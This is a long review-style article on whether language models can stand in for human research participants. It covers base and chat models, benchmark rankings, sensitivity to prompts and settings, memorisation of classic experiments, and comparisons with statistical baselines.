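In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found the same weakness in GPT-4o. When it answered 100 survey questions as 100 different respondents, the distance between its answers and people's was 0.46. When it stated the percentages directly, the distance was 0.22. In repeated tests, it gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the combinations of respondent and question.

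Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, can't fix this. Temperature divides the gap between the options' log probabilities. On some artificial tasks, the gap between GPT-4o's most likely option and the other was more than 14. A 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 14/0.85, or 17, but the service allowed a maximum of 2.

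Jang and colleagues also measured how the problem changes with training by asking models to sample from simple distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B. For OLMo 2, the distance from the target rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 over three stages of post-training. More training doesn't always increase the distance. For Qwen2.5, it was 0.203 in the base model, 0.168 in a version with extra training on code, and 0.540 in the chat version. This test doesn't include human responses, but a model that can't produce a 70/30 split on request is unlikely to produce one when imitating people.

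### Long histories and single questions

The other likely cause is that models in Psych-201 read whole sessions. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 pairs of open models and used token probabilities for both the base and chat-trained versions, which removes the difference in method. In bargaining, negotiation and other games with several rounds, the base model's probabilities correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. The result held when both versions received the same prompt format.

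The chat models won on single decisions, leading in 57 of 71 pairs on games played once and in 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. They also led in the first round of the longer games, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though the last two leads could easily be chance. From the second round on, the base models won by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

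The chat models' success on single decisions can be consistent with their poor token-probability scores in SimBench, because Shapira and colleagues used correlation, which doesn't penalize exaggeration. In an invented example, 70%, 55% and 40% of people choose the first option in three problems. A chat model gives probabilities of 99%, 50% and 1%, and a base model gives 60%, 50% and 55%. The chat model correlates perfectly with people but misses by an average of 24 percentage points, while the base model has a correlation of only 0.5 but misses by an average of 10 points.

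Shapira and colleagues think chat training pushes models towards how people ought to behave, which matches what people do in simple one-off choices but not once players start to retaliate or build reputations. In the one-off games, the chat models' predictions were indeed closer to game theory's standard solution, which also matched people's choices fairly well. Another possible explanation is that base models are better at picking up and continuing a pattern in a long text. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

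Psych-201 includes the same one-off games and some of the same repeated ones, so its small average gap for economic games may combine effects in opposite directions.

*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compares base and chat versions of six open models as simulated survey respondents and finds neither kind better for every purpose. It recommends first checking that a model does the task at all, since chat models may refuse or moralize and base models may not follow instructions.

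### Centaur on three benchmarks

Centaur-70B is a Llama base model further trained on transcripts from Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On Psych-201 tasks outside its training data, it matched people better than the base model by an average d of 0.28. The standard error is 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.48. Even so, training on human behaviour after the base stage can clearly make a model more human-like, although some of the gain may come from familiarity with this kind of transcript.

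In SimBench, Centaur scores 8.54, which is better than the Llama base model's 1.21 but only about half the chat version's 16.56. Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for Centaur but asked the chat model to state percentages, so comparing these two scores again mixes the effect of training with the effect of method.

The order is also different for smaller models. Minitaur-8B, a smaller version of Centaur, scores 14.50, while the Llama base model of that size scores 4.12 and the chat version scores −0.15. It's unclear why Minitaur scores higher than Centaur. Hu and colleagues ran the 70B models in a more compressed form, but when they tested that much compression on an 8B model, its score fell by only about three points.

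On BehaviorBench, Centaur ranks 2nd at matching the distribution of people's responses and 18th at predicting individual responses. Psych-201 also tests individual responses, but its score depends on the probability Centaur assigned to each one. BehaviorBench scores a single guess about each person, which puts a model at a disadvantage if its answers vary as much as people's do. Huang and colleagues also found Centaur weak on knowledge. It answered 37.7% of the economics olympiad questions correctly, compared with 65.8% for the chat model Llama 3.3 70B.

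### Where proprietary models fit in

Nobody outside the companies can give Claude, GPT or Gemini a full Psych-201 score, because it requires the probability the model assigns to whatever the participant did, including free responses such as word associations. Measuring the effect of chat training also requires the base model, which the companies don't release. Even among open models, the larger sizes of the latest Qwen generations have no public base version.

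Some services provide part of the information researchers need. Jang and colleagues could read GPT-4o's 20 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. Meister and colleagues reported token probabilities for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but only results from the other two methods for Anthropic's models. Access can differ between models and change over time, so researchers need to check the documentation for the exact version they plan to test.

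Using the probabilities of a proprietary model's 20 most likely tokens, researchers could score it on the experiments that offer a few fixed options. They would send the transcript up to each response and look up the probability of the option the person chose. For a fair comparison, they would give open chat models the same message format, because it lowers their scores too. They still could not score word associations and other free responses when the person's answer was not among the 20 tokens.

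Leaderboards that include all the main proprietary models therefore have to use repeated answers or stated percentages. Those methods can rank the finished assistants, but they can't show whether a company's unreleased base model would match people better.

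## Does a ranking survive a change of prompt, settings or wording?

Changing the prompt, settings or wording can change a model's score a lot, and in some experiments it also changes which model ranks first. Researchers have measured changes in score far more often than changes in ranking, and a large change in score doesn't imply a change in ranking. Suppose model A's answers are 0.20 away from people's and model B's are 0.24 away. If a new prompt adds 0.10 to both distances, A still leads. If it adds 0.10 to A's distance but only 0.02 to B's, B leads with 0.26 to A's 0.30. A's score changes by the same amount in both cases, so testing A alone wouldn't show whether the ranking had changed.

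### The same 85 people, simulated 252 ways

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, had language models answer two psychological scales in place of 85 people who had completed them. One scale has six items on belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve. On the other, people rate their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans, and the score is the difference between the two ratings.

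Cummins varied four of the many choices that anyone running such a simulation has to make. The first was which of nine models to use. The second was temperature (four values) for five of the models and reasoning effort (low or high) for the other four. The third was how much information about each person the prompt included: none, age and gender only, or an extensive profile. The fourth was whether the model answered all the items at once, one scale at a time or one item at a time. Together, these choices give (5 × 4 + 4 × 2) × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations, and a researcher could defend most of them.

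The two scales had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people. Across the configurations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher who tried only one could have concluded that the two attitudes were strongly related, unrelated or opposed.

Some of that range is noise. With 85 people, a 95% interval for the human correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.45. If all 232 configurations with usable results had a true correlation of 0.26 and differed only by chance, they would typically range from about −0.04 to 0.52. The actual range is much wider, so the choice of configuration matters too.

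Single comparisons are less convincing. In one, changing only the temperature moved the estimate from 0.24 to −0.18. That gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, but 270 pairs of configurations differ only in temperature, so chance alone would produce one or two gaps that large.

Cummins also checked whether each configuration ranked the 85 people correctly on each scale and whether it matched the distribution of their scores. No configuration ranked people well. The highest rank correlations were 0.40 for just-world beliefs and 0.22 for gut feelings.

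Configurations that did well on one criterion didn't reliably do well on another. In the table, a positive number means that configurations that did well on the first criterion tended to do well on the second.

| Criteria compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ordering people on one scale, and ordering them on the other | 0.40 |
| Ordering people on the just-world scale, and matching its distribution | 0.38 |
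| Matching the distribution of one scale, and matching that of the other | 0.12 |
| Ordering people on the gut-feelings scale, and matching its distribution | 0.00 |
| Matching the just-world distribution, and recovering the correlation between the scales | −0.13 |
| Ordering people on the just-world scale, and recovering the correlation between the scales | −0.27 |

Most of these numbers are small, so the criteria are closer to unrelated than opposed. The negative ones may come from the extensive profiles, which generally helped models rank people but also made the answers on both scales depend on the same few details. That could make the scales look more closely related than they are.

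The best configuration can even change with the sample of people. Cummins split the 85 people into two halves at random and picked the configuration that came closest to the human correlation in the first half, which was 0.165. It was off by 0.003. In the second half, the same configuration gave −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.357. The halves were small and their human correlations differed, so much of this failure is probably noise, but a researcher with 85 participants would face the same noise.

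### One published result, repeated 66 ways

Cummins's second study re-examined a highly cited result. *Out of One, Many* used the early model GPT-3 to simulate participants in the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running political survey. For each participant, GPT-3 was given all but one of their answers and predicted the missing one. The paper then tested whether the predictions were related to the other answers as strongly as the participants' real answers were.

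Cramér's V measures how strongly two variables are associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), the association between party and presidential vote was 0.48 in the human data and 0.37 with GPT-3's predictions. The association between interest in politics and discussing it with others was 0.40 in the human data and 0.16 with GPT-3's predictions. Across all such pairs, the human and GPT-3 values correlated at 0.72.

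Cummins repeated the task for 500 of the respondents, using 66 configurations of four newer models. Thirteen configurations produced no usable result, in some cases because the models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race. For the other 53, the correlation ran from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Leaving out the three sensitive questions made all 66 usable and widened the range to between 0.01 and 0.86.

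GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four models, had the top score, 0.84, at a temperature of 1.5 and with a prompt that described each person in a short narrative. Among configurations with complete predictions for at least 100 of the 500 respondents, the highest correlation was 0.78, so the top configuration must have had complete predictions for fewer than 100. Comparing average errors also gives a different result. GPT-3's values for Cramér's V were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.08 to 0.19 for the 53 configurations. Cramér's V tends to be too high in small samples, which may explain part of that difference.

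The best configuration also differs between the two studies. GPT-3.5 Turbo with full personal details and a temperature of 1.5 best reproduced the associations in the election survey, but it was only at the 27th percentile for reproducing the correlation between the just-world and gut-feelings scales.

Cummins compares configurations, each of which includes a model, and does not rank the models separately under different groups of settings. The studies therefore show that the best configuration changes with the task and the criterion. They do not show how often two models would swap places if a researcher changed the temperature for both.

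### Which choices move the answers most

In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh tried to find out which choice matters most. The choices included the persona, the framing of the question, the temperature and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Their grid had 2,592 cells across six models, with 600 specifications, and used three questions from the 2024 ANES.

The measure η² is the share of the variation in answers associated with one choice, such as the model or the framing of the question. On gun control, the framing accounted for 16% and the model for 6.5%. On the other two questions, the model accounted for the largest share. Whether a prompt's wording matters more than the choice of model can therefore depend on the political question being asked.

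The difference between simulated supporters of the two parties had a consistent direction in 95% of cases on two of the questions and 83% on the third. On the well-posed questions, however, the difference was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as in the human survey. It is therefore much safer to rely on the simulations for the direction of a party difference than for its size.

All six models could have moved together, so a large share for framing doesn't mean that framing reorders them. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that asking models to reason explicitly before answering made their distributions less like people's, across model families and sizes. A leaderboard that used such a prompt for every model would understate how closely they all match people, but it might still rank them in the right order.

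Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 specifications, the effect in language models ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could search these for settings under which three models from different companies all showed human-like anchoring, then present the agreement as a check that the result is general. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their choices before collecting data, would make such a search harder to hide.

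Some changes of prompt make little difference. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found only small differences between several versions of an instruction to answer as a consistent survey respondent, some of which added a sentence about keeping to the values and opinions in the earlier answers. By contrast, telling the models to be inconsistent made them agree with people less often than chance, so they weren't simply ignoring the instructions.

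When a model's answers change between two prompts, part of the change comes from randomness. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) therefore runs the same prompt twice with different random seeds and counts how often the prediction changes. If 8% of predictions changed between two runs of one prompt and 10% changed between two prompts, the new wording would have had little effect. Researchers who report only the change between prompts can mistake randomness for sensitivity to the prompt.

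A model's version is also a setting, and users of a proprietary model don't always control it. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which compares successive releases in ten product lines, warns that a model's behaviour can change between versions without announcement, and not always in the same direction. A ranking published under a product's name may therefore describe a version that users can no longer access.

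### Small rewordings that change the meaning

A good simulator should ignore changes in wording that don't matter to people and respond to those that do. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested the second requirement in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They changed the meaning of 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research by altering only a few words, or even a single letter.

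The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models also rated the scenarios, ten times each. The researchers warned both people and models that some of the behaviour might seem bizarre and that the strange words were not errors.

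The table shows the average ratings for five of the scenarios.

| Original | Reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | … to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | … rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
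| Trying to find the owner of an expensive briefcase | … to find its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Driving an hour out of one's way to pick up a friend | … a second out of one's way | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

GPT-4o-mini's rating of the traps changed considerably, but not enough to count as approval of killing rats. Most of the other changes hardly affected its ratings. Across all 30 scenarios, the average gap between its ratings and people's grew from 0.9 to 2.8 points on this eight-point scale.

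| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur-70B | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

On the original scenarios, three of the models tie and the fourth is barely behind, so a benchmark made of these items would not have distinguished them. On the reworded scenarios, Llama and Centaur score higher than the two GPT models. They also changed their ratings more than the GPT models did, though only about half as much as people did.

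Thirty scenarios are too few to be sure of the order. A rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.36 to 0.81 for Llama and from 0.12 to 0.70 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The order of the two open models also depends on the measure, since Llama has the higher correlation and Centaur the larger change in ratings. The drop in correlation is much more certain than the new ranking, because for all four models it was far larger than chance would explain.

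Schröder and colleagues argue that a language model generalizes to texts that look similar, but is not guaranteed to generalize to situations that mean similar things. They also cite related tests of whether models can work out what another person knows. When a story described a container as transparent, models failed to account for a person being able to see what was inside. *Probable but Not Valid* cites research showing the opposite failure, in which models' answers changed in response to changes in survey wording that don't affect people's answers.

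One reply to this criticism is that the four models are old. Two of them are small or early GPT models, and Schröder and colleagues note that larger models handle opposites such as "good" and "bad" better. Today's strongest models might detect that "rightfully" has replaced "wrongfully". The result shows that a near-perfect score on familiar items can hide a serious weakness, but it doesn't establish that current models have the same one.

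The method may also have made the models look worse. As in the earlier research, the models' prompt included example scenarios with ratings, which could have led them to treat the new scenarios as similar to the examples. Some reworded scenarios are also close to nonsense, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. People gave that one an average rating of 0.8 but disagreed widely, so the average may reflect confusion as much as moral judgement.

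A third reply is that most real studies don't depend on noticing a changed letter. Cummins cites research by Hewitt and colleagues on 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. GPT-4's estimates of those effects correlated at 0.85 with the actual results. That is a broader and more typical test than 30 altered scenarios, but it doesn't measure the same ability. A model could predict the average effect of ordinary experiments well and still misread an unusual one.

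Centaur's developers had made the stronger claim that it could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". The reworded scenarios are a counterexample. They also show no benefit from training on human behaviour, since Centaur did about as well on them as the Llama model it came from. This is consistent with Centaur's average gain over Llama on Psych-201, because a model can improve on average without improving on every kind of item.

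### Famous experiments in disguise

A model that has read about a famous experiment could give the typical human answer without having any general tendency to behave that way. A preprint from August 2026 tested this with five classics. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge which of several lines matches another after hearing the rest of the group give the same wrong answer. The other four cover:

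- anchoring
- framing, where describing the same outcomes as gains or losses changes which option people choose
- the sunk cost effect, where people continue a failing project because they have already invested in it
- minimal groups, where people favour their own group even if its basis is trivial

Each experiment had a familiar version and a disguised one with the same structure but different content. Strings of symbols replaced Asch's lines, invented commodities replaced well-known quantities, and a fictional logistics failure replaced the disease outbreak in the framing problem. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. This separates two possible signs of familiarity, an effect that appears only when the prompt names the experiment and one that disappears when the content is new.

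The table shows how often three open models went along with the wrong majority in the conformity test. The researchers' figure for people is about 37%.

| Version of the test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 120B | Closest to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, not named | 0% | 0% | 0% | All tie |
| Lines, named | 0% | 0.4% | 83.3% | The Llama models |
| Symbols, named | 0.8% | 0% | 39.2% | GPT-OSS 120B |
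| Lines, named, agreeable persona | 10.0% | 46.2% | 96.7% | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Symbols, named, agreeable persona | 2.2% | 3.8% | 85.8% | Llama 3.3 70B, narrowly |

Here the order of the models does change. GPT-OSS is the furthest from people on the named line task and by far the closest on the named symbol task, though the human figure comes from the original kind of experiment and is only a rough guide for symbols. Llama 3.3 70B looks fairly human with lines and an agreeable persona, but its conformity almost vanishes with symbols, as it would if the model were recalling the famous experiment. GPT-OSS keeps most of its conformity under the same change.

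GPT-OSS could apparently find the right answer in the conformity task, because in some transcripts it stated the correct line and then followed the group anyway. It may have recognized the experiment and given the expected response, or treated the word "conformity" as a hint about what to do. Giving the experiment the wrong name would help separate these explanations, but the researchers haven't done that yet.

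Only GPT-OSS took the other four tests. The table gives the size of the first four effects for this model, without a persona.

| Effect | People | Familiar, not named | Familiar, named | Disguised, not named | Disguised, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

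Framing, like conformity, appears only when the prompt names the experiment, but it is larger in the disguised version, so the model can't simply have been repeating a memorized statistic. Anchoring depends instead on the content. The anchor didn't affect GPT-OSS's answers when the model had learned the true quantity, but the model more or less repeated the anchor when the quantity was invented. That is arguably sensible, because the prompt contained no other information. The sunk cost effect never appeared.

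The main result in the minimal-group test was GPT-OSS's refusal to divide points between the familiar groups. It refused in 23.8% of trials when the prompt named the study and gave no persona, but in about 2% with either an agreeable or a disagreeable persona. The remaining answers showed some favouritism, but comparisons between conditions are unreliable because each condition is missing a different share of answers.

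The researchers had planned to give the model one replication score but dropped the idea after seeing these results. Any tolerance wide enough for five such different effects was too loose to tell them apart. For anchoring, an average would also hide that the model never showed the partial pull that people show. Without the name, the two versions give 0 and 0.95, which average to 0.48, almost exactly the human value of 0.49. The researchers instead report a "replication profile" for each effect, which gives its direction, size and the conditions under which it appears. These profiles come mostly from one model and one disguised scenario per experiment, so they may not hold for other models or disguises.

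Another way to protect against familiarity is to use unpublished results. *Beyond Averages* uses a 2010 experiment in which Korean consumers chose instant noodles under 12 promotional offers. The models reproduced people's preferences under the different offers reasonably well. That is hard to explain by memory of the results, so familiarity probably isn't the only reason that models match average human behaviour. The models did worse on the distribution of how much people bought, especially its variability and unusually large or small purchases.

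### When researchers compare the order itself

Only a few of these experiments let us compare how models rank before and after a change. The conformity test does so for three models and the moral scenarios for four. In both, the researchers changed the content of the task or what the prompt revealed about it. Huang and colleagues' results also let us compare rankings from two elicitation methods, and these only partly agree.

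The most direct test of paraphrasing comes from a related use of language models, in which one model grades the answers of others. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) graded the work of four models with five paraphrases of the grading prompt and compared the resulting rankings. The comparison uses Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

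Four models form six pairs, so swapping two adjacent models lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. When the task was to judge whether answers to factual questions were correct, τ was 0.18, which means about 41% of the pairs changed order from one paraphrase to another. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model anywhere from first to last.

The ranking didn't change at all for open-ended conversations. Two other tasks, grading summaries and conversations with a persona, fell in between, and the top model depended on the paraphrase. Grading isn't the same as answering as a participant, so these rates may not apply to comparisons with human behaviour. But they show that a paraphrase can change a ranking even when it keeps the meaning the same.

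## Is the top model close to people, or only closer than its rivals?

The top model is often closer to people than its rivals are without being close to them, and a ranking can't show this because it gives only the models' order. In CogGym, for example, the best model's R² on text is 0.59, far below the human ceiling of 0.93. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) examines this distance in more detail by comparing 37 models with real employees and with a statistical program that contains no language model.

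### One survey and three reference points

In 2020, 263 employees in Lithuania answered 68 questions about their performance and engagement at work and their attitudes to change. Each model simulated 100 of these people. For each person, it was given 11 facts, such as age, education and job level, but not the person's real answers, and it answered all 68 questions in one reply.

The score measures how similar a set of answers is to those of all 263 employees, and 1 is a perfect match.

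| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The same 100 people | 0.89 |
| Statistical baseline, fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.82 |
| Best model (MiniMax M3) | 0.81 |
| Median model | 0.71 |
| Lowest model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.59 |

The real answers score less than 1 because the 100 people are only a sample of the 263.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined six properties of the answers. Five of them make up the score.

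| Property | Why it matters to a researcher | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution: how often people choose each answer | Percentages and averages depend on it | 25% |
| Correlation: which questions people answer alike | Studies of how attitudes relate depend on it | 25% |
| Reliability: how consistently people answer the questions on one scale | It shows whether a total for that scale means anything | 20% |
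| Indirect effect: how attitudes relate to performance through engagement | It tests an explanation, not just a link | 20% |
| Group differences, such as managers against other staff | Comparisons between groups depend on them | 10% |
| Factor structure: whether questions cluster into the same traits | It shows whether the questionnaire measures what its designers intended | Reported separately |

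Among the employees, attitudes to change had a standardized link of 0.42 with engagement, and engagement had a link of 0.39 with performance after adjusting for attitudes. The indirect effect is the product of these two links, 0.42 × 0.39, or 0.16. A model loses 0.2 on this part for every 0.1 by which it misses that value.

### A baseline that can't read

The statistical baseline is a Gaussian copula. It uses two things from the human data: how often people choose each answer to each question, and how strongly the answers to each pair of questions go together. To create an artificial employee, the program draws 68 random numbers from a bell curve, linked so that closely related questions tend to get similar numbers. It then converts each number into an answer:

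xⱼ = Fⱼ⁻¹(Φ(zⱼ))

Here zⱼ is the random number for question j, Φ turns it into a percentile, and Fⱼ⁻¹ finds the human answer at that percentile. Suppose 10% of people answer 1, 20% answer 2, 40% answer 3, 20% answer 4 and 10% answer 5. A random number of 1 falls at the 84th percentile, so the artificial employee answers 4. The program uses no information about what the questions mean.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models. The baseline used 163 people's answers to the same questionnaire, which the models didn't have, and a researcher with a new questionnaire couldn't build such a baseline. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) fits similar baselines to the same people it evaluates them against, and treats these baselines as reference points rather than competitors.

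The 163 employees are also among the 263 whose answers define a perfect score. *Probable but Not Valid*, a follow-up by the same researchers, removed this advantage by scoring everything against only the other 100 people. The baseline's average fell to 0.75. A second sample of 100 real employees averaged 0.79, and the best language model, now MiniMax M2.7, scored 0.84.

A model can hardly match human responses more closely than other people do, so a total based on 100 respondents isn't precise enough to compare the best models with real people. The component scores are more informative. On distributions, the second human sample scored 0.99, while no model scored above 0.90. On the indirect effect, the two human samples scored only 0.56 against each other.

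### How MiniMax M3 came first

The order of the models changes a lot from one part of the score to another.

| Part | Closest model | MiniMax M3's place | The same 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, 0.90 | 29th | 1.00 |
| Correlation | MiniMax M2.7, 0.81 | 12th | 0.92 |
| Reliability | MiniMax M2.7 and Llama 4 Scout, 0.98 | 7th | 0.99 |
| Indirect effect | MiniMax M3, 1.00 | 1st | 0.71 |
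| Group differences | Qwen3.5 397B, 0.65 | 4th | 0.67 |

Across the 37 models, the rankings on distribution and correlation agree moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The rankings on distribution and the indirect effect are negatively correlated, at −0.37. Grok 4.1 Fast, the closest model on distributions, scores zero on the indirect effect.

MiniMax M3 ranks first because of the indirect effect, the noisiest part of the score. Even the 100 people's real answers missed the value for all 263 by 0.15, so a near-perfect match from a sample of that size is partly luck. Without the indirect effect, and with the other weights scaled up to total 100%, MiniMax M3 drops to 18th with 0.77. MiniMax M2.7 then leads the models with 0.82, while the baseline scores 0.85 and the real answers score 0.93. The gap between the real answers and MiniMax M3 grows from 0.07 to 0.16.

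The finding that the best model only equals the baseline depends on how the score's five parts are weighted. With weights that favour the indirect effect and group differences, MiniMax M3 scores 0.80, the same as the real answers, while the baseline scores 0.70. Weighting all five parts equally hardly affects the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.99 with the original), but using only correlation and reliability changes it considerably (0.50).

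The sixth property, factor structure, doesn't support the total ranking either. On one of the four questionnaires, the questions clustered in MiniMax M3's answers no more like they did in people's answers than if the questions had been shuffled at random.

The order also changed when the researchers corrected a mistake in the first version of their audit. They hadn't reversed the models' answers to negatively worded questions, such as "I don't like changes", before comparing them with people's answers.

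The 11 newer models added in the follow-up didn't narrow the gap with people. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.74, and GPT-6.1 Sol came last of all 47 models with 0.51. The newer models ran with little or no reasoning, which may have held some of them back.

### Differences that the total conceals

The models' answers vary too little. Across the 68 questions, one person's answers have a standard deviation of 1.19 points on average, compared with 0.79 for the models. People choose an end of the scale 27% of the time, compared with about 5% for the models. The general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues checked on BehaviorBench had the same weakness.

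A model can match people's average answer without matching how much their answers vary. Thirty people rated the statement "I don't like changes" 2.07 out of 5 on average, and GPT-5.4-mini, playing the same people, averaged 1.99. But the model answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts, while the people's answers ranged from 1 to 4.

Other models' answers varied more, but the variation usually didn't match the differences between real people. Across 31 models, the average correlation between a model's answer and the real person's answer to this question was 0.05. The models relied mostly on one fact in the profile, how relevant the person found recent changes at work. This fact had a correlation of −0.72 with the models' answers but only −0.14 with people's answers.

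Part of the problem is that the profiles contain little useful information. In the follow-up, a regression fitted to real employees used the same profile facts to predict other employees' answers, and it improved on the general answer frequencies by only 1%. No model could do much better unless it captured relationships between the profile facts and people's answers that the regression missed. But a model with so little information should make only cautious distinctions between people.

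Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also trained classifiers to tell artificial employees from real ones. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random artificial employee as more likely to be artificial than a random real one. The median AUC across the 37 models was 0.99, and MiniMax M3 scored 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers couldn't tell the output of a copula fitted to all 263 people from real employees' answers. The models' answers are therefore easy to recognize, though a classifier can exploit differences that don't matter for a particular study.

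The next test has a clearer practical meaning. For each model, the researchers fitted a regression to its artificial employees, predicting performance from attitudes and engagement, and then applied it to real people whom they had held out. The measure was

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is a person's real performance score, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average. Unlike the squared correlation in CogGym, this R² falls below zero when the predictions are worse than giving everyone the average.

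A regression fitted to real people's answers scored 0.28. Regressions fitted to the models' answers averaged −0.14, and 20 of the 37 scored below zero. The one for MiniMax M3 scored −0.24, while the one for MiniMax M2.7 matched the 0.28 from real people. A model's total similarity score was a poor predictor of its result on this test, with a rank correlation of 0.21. The held-out group had only about 80 people, so differences of less than about 0.1 mean little.

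The models also produced relationships that the human data didn't support. The researchers chose seven indirect effects that were small and not statistically significant among the employees. Four of the seven were significant and larger than 0.10 in the models' combined answers. Individual models typically produced two such effects, and MiniMax M3 produced one. However, a non-significant effect isn't necessarily zero. For one of the four, the human estimate was 0.09 and the models' was 0.22, so the models may have overestimated a real effect.

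### The same words from everyone

Models show the same lack of variety on a much simpler task. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) used data from 106 people who had one minute to name as many words beginning with F as they could. They asked 34 models, in 45 configurations, to play each person. The prompt gave the person's age, education and number of correct words, so the model didn't have to guess how many words to produce.

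The table covers some of the 21 configurations that stayed close to the requested number. All of them produced about 1,790 words in total, as the people did.

| Source | Different words | Words that only one respondent gave |
|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 193 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 158 | 40 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 20 |

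Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first by a clear margin, yet it produced fewer than half as many different words as people did. It was far closer to people in how strongly it favored common English words. The correlation between how common a word is and how often it was given was 0.54 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.55 for people.

When Qiu and colleagues drew each simulated person from a randomly chosen model, the group still lacked human variety, probably because the models' vocabularies overlap so much. Variety was also low when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the answers of all 37 models for each employee. The result scored 0.56, lower than any individual model, although averaging would remove some variety even from real people's answers.

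### The same statistical test, with people and with models

Researchers usually run an experiment to reach a conclusion, so a more direct test is whether a model's data would lead them to the same conclusion as human data. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) had 522 people rate the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw only the headlines, and the others also saw an AI-generated label such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". Three models gave ratings in the role of those same people, and the researchers ran the same tests on every set of ratings.

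The label had a statistically significant effect on the ratings given by people and by all three models, so a researcher who looked only at significance would have reached the same conclusion each time. But significance doesn't measure how large an effect is. Hoq and Weninger report the size as partial η², the label's share of the variation that remains after accounting for the other factors in the test.

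For two groups of equal size, partial η² can be converted to d, the difference between the group means in standard deviations, using d = 2√(η² / (1 − η²)). A study needs about 16/d² ratings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The third column gives this number, assuming the ratings are independent.

| Source | Effect of the label (partial η²) | Ratings needed per group | Gap between own side's and other side's headlines |
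|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 1,300 | 0.50 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | 2,000 | 0.43 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.001 | 4,000 | 0.18 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.168 | 20 | About 0 |

The sample sizes are rough because the effects are rounded, but a researcher who planned a study from Llama's data would still recruit far too few people and probably miss the real effect. Using GPT-5.2's data would make the study somewhat larger than necessary, which is a much less serious mistake.

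Uniform answers can cause this kind of error by themselves. Partial η² compares the effect with the remaining variation in the ratings. If a model shifts its ratings as much as people do but otherwise varies less, its partial η² will be larger.

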